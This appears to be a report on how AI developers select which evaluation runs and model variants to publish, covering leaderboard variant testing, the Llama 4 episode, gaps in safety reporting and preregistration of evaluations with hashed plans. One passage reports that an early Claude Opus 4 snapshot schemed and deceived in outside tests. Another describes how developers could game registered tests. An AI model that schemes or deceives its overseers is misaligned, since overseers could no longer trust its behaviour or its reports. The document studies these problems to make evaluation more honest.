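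The winner's score will still flatter it somewhat. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, show that the expected best of two or more submissions always exceeds the expected score of one, provided the scores vary at all, and two identical copies of a model that they entered on Chatbot Arena did get different scores. When the variants really differ, part of the winner's lead is real and part is luck. If their true rates have standard deviation v and the test adds noise with standard deviation s, the real part is

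share of the lead that is real = v² ÷ (v² + s²)

Suppose ten checkpoints have true rates that average 8% and vary by 1.9 points, the same as the test noise. The lowest score will average about 3.8%, but that checkpoint's true rate will be about 5.9%. Half of its apparent advantage over the average checkpoint will disappear on the next test.

Experiments give this calculation some support. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems in which a model proposes several rewrites and keeps the one that scores best on a small set of questions. In tests with selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the winner kept about the share of its lead on separate questions that such a noise model predicts.

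If the developer releases the checkpoint it chose and publishes a fresh score for it, nobody has been misled about the product. Publishing that score is misleading if the developer releases another variant, perhaps one with more fine-tuning for coding. The discarded variants can also matter, because staff may be using one internally, or because nine of the ten may have behaved so badly that outsiders should doubt the training method. A developer that says only that its final model passed is telling the truth but leaving out the evidence from those nine.

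### When the highest score is the cautious one

Regulators and security staff mainly want tests of dangerous ability to show what the model could do for a determined user. A run may fail because the scaffold was clumsy, the time limit was short or the model refused. None of these would necessarily stop an attacker who could try again with better tools. If a model solves a laboratory problem under one scaffold and fails under nine others, the success is the more important result.

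The cautious figure to publish is therefore the highest score across serious attempts. Luck will push it up a little, and the developer may add safeguards that the model didn't need. Publishing the lowest score, or an average that includes badly designed attempts, risks releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. To reduce the effect of luck while staying cautious, the developer can run each setup several times and report the highest average. It should still say how many setups it tried, since guessing alone will produce one or two high scores in fifty attempts at a multiple-choice test.

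Repeated attempts also matter for harmful requests, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. Suppose one model has an 8% chance of fulfilling each of 200 harmful prompts on any given try. After ten tries per prompt, an attacker would have succeeded at least once on about 57% of them. A second model fulfils 20 of the prompts four times in five and always refuses the other 180. It also averages 8%, but ten tries would get the attacker only those 20 prompts, or 10% of the total. Readers can distinguish the two models only if the log records the result for each prompt.

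### What a full log permits

The simplest use of a complete log is to average all runs with the same variant, scaffold, judge and type of prompt. In the worked example, the average is about 8%, whichever run the developer published. Ten runs with new prompts each time are equivalent to one test with 2,000 prompts, which reduces the standard error to 0.6 points.

Ten runs on the same 200 prompts contain much less information than 2,000 independent answers would. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent, and recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error across questions. For the model with 20 weak spots, this gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give 0.6 points, which is too small by a factor of almost three.

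Results for each prompt also make comparisons between variants more precise. If two models answer the same questions, they can be compared question by question, so a hard set of questions doesn't count against either. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. If each model answers every problem once and the results are analysed separately, the scores must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Matching the questions and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

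Runs with different judges or scaffolds measure different things, and a single average can hide that. The log lets readers see the whole spread of scores. Gringras repeated one analysis in up to 384 ways, changing choices such as which models to include, and reported how often each finding held. An apparent safety gain from a scaffold with a second, critical agent was statistically significant in 74.2% of these versions. Someone who saw only one favourable version would have thought the result much more robust.

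A developer can also average over the choices it might otherwise exploit. Messing projected that averaging over three judges and three prompts on AILuminate would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it by only another 5%. In a Chatbot Arena simulation, averaging over three judges and five prompts cut the expected gain from reporting the best of 27 variants by 43%.

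A reader who has only the lowest score but knows how many runs there were can roughly correct it by adding e(N) standard errors. For ten runs in the example, this adds 2.95 points to 5.05%, giving 8%. It is better to estimate the standard error from all the runs if possible. Using the 5% score alone would give a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 1.9, making the corrected rate too low, at about 7.4%.

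Claims of statistical significance need a similar adjustment. Suppose a customer wants evidence that the harmful rate is below 8%, using a test that has at most a 5% chance of supporting that claim when the rate is actually 8% or higher. In one planned run of 200 answers, 9 or fewer harmful answers would be enough. If the developer may pick the best of ten such runs, the usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, and the chosen run must have 6 or fewer.

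Both corrections assume that the runs are independent, which can make them badly wrong when many models are similar. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption with a method that requires every model's result on every task. They applied it to 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of 268 tasks, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again on each sample. They then measured how far the winner's score in each sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After rescaling the average excess to the full test, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Treating the 173 models as equally good and independent would have given an estimate of almost 5 points.

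Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the method cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The same calculation would work for safety scores, with a column for each run or variant and a row for each prompt, but an analyst can't include columns that the developer has withheld. Missing runs also bias the simple correction. If a developer made 50 runs and logged only the best ten, a reader who corrected for ten would still get a rate about 1.4 points too low.

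A log can also show how the developer made its choice. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a check for AI systems that carry out research on their own. The log holds each candidate's plan, code and scores on training, validation and final test data. If a system keeps preferring candidates with inflated test scores when the other evidence contradicts those scores, it is using the test scores to choose. An auditor could look for the same pattern in a developer's choice of checkpoints.

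Retesting the chosen variant on fresh prompts removes the effect of lucky selection, even if no one knows how many runs came before. The checkpoint that scored 3.8% in the earlier example would average its true rate, about 5.9%, on new prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a procedure for comparing prompts and other settings. The developer fixes a shortlist before using a separate pool of questions, then splits that pool many times, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. In the paper's experiments on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, reporting the winner's original score could change whether tuning appeared to beat the default settings.

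A retest works only if the developer can't repeat it until they get a result they like, so the log has to include retests too. Fresh prompts don't correct for a lenient judge, which will probably be just as lenient with the new answers. To detect leniency, someone has to score the same answers with other judges, and preferably have people label a sample of them.

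## Evidence that AI developers choose which runs and variants to report

The best evidence that developers choose among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site opened in 2023 and had collected about three million votes by the spring of 2025. Its organisers turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the gap between two ratings matters:

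chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win 52%.

First place on the leaderboard is good publicity. A Google model took it on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Google model on 21 November. Singh and colleagues thought it unlikely that one company could top the leaderboard twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once.

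### Twenty-seven anonymous models from Meta

That same month, Singh and colleagues contacted the organisers, LMArena, because one of their own models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. In the discussions that followed, they learned that some companies were testing several variants privately. The site's public data couldn't show how many, because the organisers apparently removed contests with private models before releasing it.

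The researchers therefore collected their own data with a script that recorded 5,864 contests on LMArena between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. In almost all of them, the script asked the models, "Who are you?" LMArena discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity, so this question also kept the script from affecting the ratings. As a further precaution, the script asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and declared a tie.

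Most of the anonymous models gave answers that identified their maker, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Meta's variants had names such as kronus, polus and spider. Another 16 Meta variants were on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Meta was about to release Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download.

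The count could be wrong in either direction. It may be too low because the answers from fourteen other models never identified their maker, and some of those models may also have been Meta's. It may be too high because a model's answer about its maker can be wrong. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers had ten or more answers for 17 of the 27 Meta variants, but only one each for two others. The same model can also appear under different names, as when Singh and colleagues themselves entered two identical copies under separate names.

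In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the paper but not this count. It argued that large companies submit more models because they develop more, and that any company may do the same. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old version had not made this clear.

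Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had competing models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Cohere also tested models privately. The paper says these private variants were for the study, while LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models from January 2025, two to three times as many as it did for OpenAI or xAI.

The audit worked because variants had to appear in public to collect votes. If Meta had ranked the 27 variants on a private test, the researchers would have had nothing to scrape. They found the variants but not their scores, which LMArena shared only with the companies, so an outsider can't tell whether the model Meta entered at the launch had beaten the other 26. Makinde and colleagues would have been in the same position if they had found the tipsters' links but couldn't open the bookmaker's pages.

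### What a choice of variants was worth

To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered pairs of Cohere models in March 2025. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 (±21/22) and 1069 (±19/23), with four other models ranked between them. The numbers after each ± are the distances from the score to the two ends of its confidence interval. The researchers also entered two checkpoints of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well enough in internal tests to be candidates for release. These scored 1059 (±18/23) and 1097 (±29/25), with nine models between them.

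LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals it had supplied for the identical copies, and that these intervals overlap. The revised paper of May 2025 includes them, and LMArena is right that the difference between the copies looks like ordinary noise. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that can keep the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from noise. The intervals for the two different checkpoints also overlap slightly, though chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time.

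The paper also includes a simulation with confusing results. According to LMArena, the original version drew scores from a normal distribution whose variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, so the gain of more than 100 points came from that choice and not from anything on the site. In the revised version, the researchers simulate contests and estimate ratings from them. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. These figures can't both be right, because testing more variants should increase the gain. The appendix supports the figure in the main text, and the other is probably left over from the original version. In the abstract of the version for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues give no simulation figure and no longer name the company with 27 variants.

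The 50-point gain is calculated for variants that differ in quality. For 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each, the appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points, due entirely to luck. LMArena's estimate for 50 tests and 3,000 votes is about 11 points. Part of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues use an approximation, multiplying the standard error of 6.34 points by √(2 ln 50), or 2.80, which is too high for a sample of 50. The exact multiplier, from the table of expected maximums, is 2.25, which gives a gain of about 14 points.

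When the variants do differ, most of the winner's lead is real. In one of the appendix's examples, where the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the exact multiplier gives the best of 50 a lead of about 47 points over the average variant, and about 43 of those would remain in a new test. LMArena considers this kind of testing a benefit of the site, since it helps companies find their best models. The part of the lead that is due to luck shrinks as new users vote. If the rating gives old and new votes equal weight, an 11-point bonus from 3,000 private votes would halve after 3,000 new votes and fall to about 1 point after 27,000. Developers usually publish a safety score in a system card only once, so it isn't corrected in this way.

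A variant can also be better at winning votes without being better at much else. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested the results on ArenaHard, which imitates the leaderboard. Raising the share of leaderboard data from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied, fairly, that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as its judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. However, Meta had provided an example with human voters a few weeks earlier.

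### Llama 4 and the model nobody could download

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a rating of 1417 on the leaderboard, enough for second place, for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The downloadable Maverick was a different variant. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, outside testers spotted the difference, and Meta explained that it had been experimenting with a version "optimized for conversationality".

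LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the rankings for style, the model dropped from second to fifth. The standard Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later, although the models' scores were so close that the gap in rank exaggerates the difference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the company had customised the model to appeal to voters.

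On its own, the leaderboard entry was a change of version that was disclosed, but poorly. The post included the word "experimental", yet a reader could easily have assumed that the score of 1417 belonged to the released model.

Critics also accused Meta of training the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the company's head of generative AI, denied this and blamed uneven results on services that had not yet set the models up properly. Some low scores did have innocent causes. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score on its index from 36 to 43 after the firm began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A".

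In January 2026 the Financial Times published a more serious account from Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes the explanation that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Suppose one variant scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 80. A developer that reports each variant's better score can publish two genuine scores of 80, although neither variant achieved both.

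If LeCun's account is accurate, it proves selection, because the team chose the variants for their scores. But the account comes from one insider who was leaving Meta. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had recently claimed almost no involvement in the language models after the original Llama. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" about the episode and had sidelined the whole generative AI group. These details make the story more believable, though they also come from LeCun. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats LeCun's statement as an admission of manipulation, but acknowledges that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove.

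### The leaderboard's current rules

LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that launches a model on the site before general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 entry, provided someone notices the difference.

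Companies may still test several variants anonymously if Arena has the capacity. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for each variant unless the company withdraws it first, then sends the company the results and removes the variant. If the company later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. This rule applies more widely than LMArena's 2025 plan, which would have marked scores only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The new policy gives no figure for how many votes are enough, though the 2025 plan set it at 2,000.

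These rules mainly address the part of the winner's score that comes from luck. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores, publication of every private result and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has adopted none of these for unreleased models, though it doesn't let a company stop a test of a public model once it has begun. A reader who sees "preliminary" therefore knows that the company tested the model privately, but not whether it was the only candidate or the best of thirty.

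### Safety tests on a different version

There is much less evidence that developers select which safety results to report than there is for capability results. Developers run most safety tests in-house, so researchers can't find hidden variants by checking a website. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies and research groups, but warned only that selection among variants might spread to safety tests. In most of the documented safety cases, the developer either published too little for anyone to judge or disclosed a change of version.

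Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had examined an early snapshot of the model. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic released a later snapshot and included Apollo's advice in the card. The case isn't evidence of selective reporting, because Anthropic chose to publish an unfavourable result on a variant it hadn't released.

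An outside tester also keeps its own results, so a developer that leaves them out of a system card runs some risk of exposure. That risk depends on whether the tester is free to publish.

Readers still have to judge whether a result on one snapshot applies to another. Apollo's finding could make the released model look worse than it was if later training reduced the deception. Tests of dangerous abilities can err in the other direction, because a model that is trained further after testing may gain abilities that the tested snapshot lacked. The helpful-only snapshots that Anthropic used for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have this weakness. Readers can see the problem if the developer names the snapshot, but measuring the effect of the later training requires another test.

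Developers sometimes change the test itself and disclose the change. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, according to McCaslin and colleagues, to make it harder and more realistic. That is a sensible reason, but a harder test of dangerous knowledge also produces lower scores, which make the model look safer when compared with other companies' results on the original test.

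Many developers now publish more than one set of results. In a review of nine AI providers, *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven published numerical safety results and six compared the safety of different releases. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has safety scores for several variants, and Google reported changes in safety and refusals between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the card for Grok 4.1, xAI corrected an error in its earlier reporting. These comparisons make it harder to conceal a decline from one release to the next, but they don't cover the checkpoints that a company tested and abandoned in between.

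### Missing and late safety results

Google's release of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 is a clear case of non-disclosure. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard summary for evaluation results, examined the launch post and the documentation for programmers. Google wrote in the post that its Responsibility and Safety Committee had reviewed the model to identify potential risks, but it gave no concrete findings, didn't name the benchmarks and didn't explain in detail how testers had tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The review must have produced some findings, but there is no evidence that Google withheld them because they were bad.

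Some safety results are published late. SemiAnalysis counted 31 Chinese models with a matching safety result, and 22 of them were available to use before that result was published. The staff may simply have been busy. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write safety reports on aggressive commercial schedules, often with several teams working under intense time pressure. However, a company that publishes after launch also has more time to see how the public reacts and decide what to include.

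Larger surveys find the same imbalance between technical and safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards, the shorter documents that accompany many models. Technical categories of information appeared in more than 90% of the cards, but safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. As with the Chinese models that had no safety results, the developers may have hidden bad results or never run the tests.

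*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* counted safety-related words in the cards of downloadable models and found that their frequency depended more on who had developed the model than on its popularity or technical features. Cards for Meta's and Google's models had relatively many such words, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. This suggests that much of the variation comes from company habits. If developers decided what to report for each model based on its results, there would probably be larger differences within each company. But the study did not count test results. Many safety sections contained only general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", without saying how anyone had tested it or when its safeguards failed. A company could print the same warning with every model and still withhold the worst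 scores.

Developers sometimes have good reasons for leaving things out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with McCaslin and colleagues' standard and found that developers differed considerably. Some missing details would be easy to add, such as the number of questions in a test or the scores of human experts, which a developer could copy from the benchmark's original paper. It's hard to see what a company would gain by hiding those. Example questions are more sensitive because they could help someone make a weapon. The researchers suggest that developers publish as much as they safely can and show the rest to an independent third party. Without such a check, the public may be unable to tell whether a developer withheld something for security reasons or because it was embarrassing.

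The safety practice closest to selective reporting is testing or publishing results only with safeguards in place. McCaslin and colleagues list it among selective practices, citing Bowen and colleagues. It is selective if the developer also ran the test without safeguards, disliked the result and left it out, but if the developer never ran that test, the evaluation was inadequate and there was no result to withhold. Readers usually can't tell which happened from a system card that reports only the result with safeguards.

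### Matching the results to the model in use

Even a full set of safety results may describe a model that customers no longer use. *Silent Updates* found no public mechanism tying published evaluations to the model running at any of the nine providers. Google, for instance, offers programmers a name that automatically points to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to a series of different systems over nineteen months. A programmer could read the safety results for one system, keep the same name in the code and end up using another.

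A case like Llama 4 would be harder to discover with most of the leading commercial models, because people can't download them. With Llama 4, people could download the standard Maverick and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard. If a company tested a cautious variant of a commercial model for its system card and sold a less cautious one, outsiders could repeat the published tests and notice a different score, but they would have to rule out other explanations, such as a different system prompt, a different judge or an update since the test.

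*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting template, asks developers whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and whether the published results come from a version other than the released one. It also asks how they deal with the "file-drawer" risk, named after the drawer where researchers leave studies they decide not to publish. A developer who admits to unreported tests gives readers a reason to ask for the missing scores, but a false denial would be difficult to expose.

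## Registering an evaluation before it is run

A developer's claim to have reported every run would be easier to check if the developer had published its plans before running the tests. Readers could compare the report with the plan and ask about any planned run that was missing. At present, they often can't tell how a developer ran the tests it did report. In a database of about 102,000 published results, *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outsiders supplied about 17%.

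### What goes into the plan

The table shows a possible plan for the harmful-request test in the earlier example. The developer wants to use 200 prompts to show that its model fulfils fewer than 8% of harmful requests.

| Field | Example entry | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model fingerprint | Hash of the final model file | Testing a more cautious checkpoint |
| Test version | Version number and hash of all 200 prompts | Switching to an easier version |
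| Prompts and scaffold | Full system prompt, no tools | Adding a protective prompt |
| Judge | Exact model version and full instructions | Choosing a lenient judge |
| Seeds | One listed seed per prompt | Trying other seeds for a luckier score |
| Number of runs | One | Repeating the test and keeping the best score |
| Stopping rule | Stop only after all 200 prompts | Stopping while the score looks good |
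| Main measure | Share of the 200 answers that the judge marks harmful | Promoting a more flattering measure |
| Pass threshold | 9 or fewer harmful answers | Moving the threshold afterwards |
| Crashed runs | Retry once with the same settings, then count as harmful | Dropping awkward cases |
| Publication | The plan and all scores within 30 days, pass or fail | Withholding a failure |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. An outsider who uses the model over the internet can't calculate this code and has to trust the version name. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model the study was meant to test.

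A seed is the starting number for a model's random choices. Not every company's service accepts one, so the plan also needs to state the exact number of runs. "Up to ten runs" would be a poor entry because the developer could stop at the first score of 5% or less. In the earlier example, the developer had about an even chance of getting such a score.

The rule for crashed runs or unreadable answers can decide whether a result looks good or bad. When Gringras counted answers as unsafe if the scoring software couldn't read them, one scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the multiple-choice tests by 1.6 points. When those answers were left out, the scaffold raised the score by 0.6 points. Both rules are defensible, so there is good reason to pick one before seeing the scores.

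Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, provide a similar template for studies that use language models to label data. They add a limit on invalid answers, and if a model exceeds it, the researcher moves on to the next one. They also want the rules for choosing a model to be precise enough for a third party to apply. This standard is useful for the other fields too, since an entry such as "a suitable judge" would leave most of the choice open.

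Developers and testers rarely publish even the pass threshold. Manifund's *PRML*, the fundraising page of a project that makes registration software, describes a check of 29 case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The sandbox asks participants to publish their thresholds, but a reader could work out the rule for passing in only three of the case studies, and only one gave an explicit number.

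### Publishing the hash of a confidential plan

Some plans can't be public. Prompts about biological weapons could help an attacker, and a plan might reveal a product that the company hasn't announced. The developer can publish a hash of the plan instead:

published code = SHA-256(random text + plan)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code, or to find two files with the same code. The developer calculates the code for a file containing the evaluation plan and some random text, then sends the code to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the time and never sees the plan. After the run, the developer releases the file, and anyone can recalculate the code. If the developer has changed a threshold in the plan from 9 to 19, for example, the new code won't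 match the signed one.

The random text stops outsiders from guessing the plan's contents. Without it, someone who knew everything in the plan except the threshold could calculate the code for every threshold from 0 to 200 and see which one matched.

In PRML, the software that Manifund describes, the user enters nine fields, including the threshold, measure, dataset and seed. The program then calculates a SHA-256 hash and obtains an independent timestamp. The user can also enter the hash in a public log designed to make later changes detectable. After the run, anyone can check the receipt on their own computer, and the program returns "pass", "fail" or "tampered". The project's founder says this proves only that the user set the threshold first, not that the result is correct. PRML also does not yet have a standard way to link the plan to evidence from the run, so a developer could register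 one setup and run another.

Secret plans create another loophole, because a developer could register fifty plans with different judges and thresholds, then reveal only the one its model passed. The World Cup hoaxer did much the same with tweets from a locked account. A registry could make this harder by numbering each developer's entries and requiring the name of the test and a date for revealing the plan in plain text. It could then list the plans the developer never revealed, and readers could treat them as possible failures.

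### Changes of plan and exploratory runs

Evaluation plans sometimes have to change, for instance when a judge model goes out of service or a bug ruins half the answers. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase evaluation procedure that allows for this. Evaluators register their goals, design and project plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting data. They can then keep successive versions of the plan in a system such as GitHub, which records each edit. At the end of the sixth phase, they file a final report alongside the original plan and explain every deviation.

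Each entry in the list of deviations should give the original plan, the change, the date, the reason, and whether anyone had seen results by then. A change made after a disappointing score deserves more suspicion than one made before the model's first answer. If possible, the developer should also publish the result under the original plan.

The PRML project has recorded a deviation from its own plan. It had promised to stop seeking money if no other software adopted PRML by 1 December 2026. In August it moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and decided that a customer requiring a PRML receipt, or a paid contract, would also count as success. A dated correction on the Manifund page attributes the change to the timing of funding decisions, so readers can judge whether that justifies a later deadline and an easier test.

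A developer can still explore after registering an evaluation. During training it will run many tests to find problems, and it may notice something unexpected in the answers. Such exploratory results can be important, but they are more likely to be flukes than confirmatory results are, because the developer picked them out after seeing the data. Confirmatory results come from runs and analyses that the developer specified in advance. Carro and colleagues suggest naming two sets of tests at the start, one for checking progress during development and one for use only on the final model. A run log could label each run in the same way, provided the developer assigns the label before the run starts.

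### A registered study of scaffolds

Gringras registered the plan for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a large study, on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository that timestamps documents. The study tested six models both directly and in three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. The second adds a critic, another copy of the model that checks the answer. The third, map-reduce, splits each question into smaller ones and combines the answers. Four benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, the handling of safe and unsafe requests, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

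Gringras used a pilot of about 130 cases per configuration only to test the software, and discarded the pilot data before the analysis. The main study collected 62,808 answers. It excluded 2,696 of them, mostly empty responses and answers from the wrong Gemini model, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

The plan defined in advance what would count as no meaningful difference. Gringras chose a margin of two percentage points, as the smallest change that might plausibly affect a decision to release a model. To count as equivalent to direct use, a scaffold's whole 90% confidence interval had to lie between −2 and +2 points. ReAct and the critic each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, with intervals of 0.3 to 1.2 and 0.3 to 1.4 respectively, so both passed. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points and failed. ReAct and the critic would also have failed with a one-point margin, so a researcher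 who chose the margin after seeing the results could have reported either conclusion about them.

The averages hid large differences. The critic lowered scores on the bias benchmark by about 7.6 points and raised them on the truthfulness benchmark by 4.1. Only four of the twelve pairings of scaffold and benchmark met the two-point standard. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Registering an average in advance protects it from manipulation, but the average can still be a poor guide to how a particular model scores.

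Gringras had also registered a prediction for each of the four benchmarks. Only the prediction that the critic would reduce sycophancy held up. Without the registration, the other three would have been easy to leave out.

The paper lists nine deviations from the plan. It marks four as resolved because the current version follows the original plan. The rest include a different statistical model, a sixth AI model added to the planned five, and a configuration error that halved the maximum answer length for the scaffolds. Gringras had listed 29 analytic choices in advance and expected to try between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations. The main analysis varied only three choices, in 18 combinations, and the exploratory analysis varied nine, in 384 combinations. Readers can therefore see from the list how much of the planned checking is still missing.

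Some problems were more serious. The sycophancy questions in the original plan turned out not to measure a safety property, so Gringras registered an addendum with new ones and kept the old ones as a control. An earlier version of the paper scored refusals by searching for keywords, although the plan called for a model to judge them. Compared with the registered judge, the keyword method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Registration didn't prevent this mistake, but anyone who compared the earlier version with the plan could have spotted it.

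### Rehearsing before registering

Tipsters can't watch a match before they bet on it, but a developer can run its evaluation in private as often as it likes and register only when it expects to pass. The plan, the timestamp and the registered run would all be genuine, but the developer would have known the result when it made the prediction.

Thomas and colleagues point out that registration normally protects a study because the data don't exist yet, whereas anyone can run a released language model immediately and repeatedly. The registration's timestamp therefore has to predate the data, not just the report. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of academic AI evaluations that Gringras co-wrote, states that its registration predates the preprint. This rules out a plan written after publication, but it doesn't show that the plan also predates the data.

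Suppose the developer in the example tries fifty sets of 200 prompts on a model with a true harmful rate of 8%. The best set will produce about eight harmful answers, a rate of 4%. The developer registers that set and specifies that the model passes with nine or fewer harmful answers. If the model answers much the same way each time, it will probably pass again. On 200 fresh prompts of the same kind, it would have about a 4% chance of passing.

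Fresh prompts help less if the developer has already used trial runs to find a lenient judge or a protective system prompt. The plan will then list these openly as the registered settings. Readers can object to an odd choice of judge, but they won't know if the developer tried eleven others first.

Banning trial runs would be a mistake even if anyone could enforce the ban. Developers need them to fix their software and to find dangerous behaviour while they can still train it away. A model that fails in private, gets more training and then passes may really have become safer. Registration should allow trial runs without letting developers know the result of the registered run in advance.

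Carro and colleagues suggest that outside feedback on public plans discourages evaluators from registering a study they have already finished. If a reviewer or regulator requires even a minor change, the finished study no longer matches the plan. This should work well for a clinical trial that took three years. It is a much weaker deterrent for AI evaluations, because a developer could often make the change and rerun the test the same afternoon.

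### Keeping the result unknown

An outsider can write the test prompts and keep them secret. The developer commits to one version of the model and provides access to it, and the outsider runs the test and scores the answers. This prevents the developer from choosing easy prompts or training the model on them. But if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer could save the prompts, so the outsider can't safely reuse them. The outsider also has to limit the number of attempts. If a developer may submit ten equally unsafe models, each with a true rate of 8%, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one passes the 200-prompt test. Readers also have to trust that the outsider is competent and doesn't depend on the developer for income.

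Test items written after registration can't leak beforehand, so they are the closest equivalent to a match that hasn't started. However, nobody knows in advance how hard they will be. A threshold of nine harmful answers might be strict for one set of items and generous for another. To address this, the plan could name an older model to answer the same items and set the threshold as the difference between the two models' counts of harmful answers. The people writing the items could still make them too easy, through haste or to please the developer, so the plan should also specify who they are and how they will work.

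A third option is to draw the test items at random from a large bank. The developer first publishes the model's fingerprint. A public source of random numbers named in the plan, such as a national lottery, then selects 200 items from a bank of 20,000. Even a developer that has practised on the entire bank can't choose a favourable subset. The model's score will vary by about 1.9 points around its rate for the whole bank. However, a developer that has seen the bank can train the model to refuse those 20,000 requests without making it much safer on others. The developer can also publish fingerprints for several models and hope that one gets a favourable draw, unless each fingerprint counts as an attempt and stays on the record.

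Registering all twelve sets of judge instructions that Zhang compared, and reporting the average and range of the results, would be better than drawing one set at random. A draw would stop the developer from picking the most lenient set, but it could have almost tripled DeepSeek V3's harmful rate by chance.

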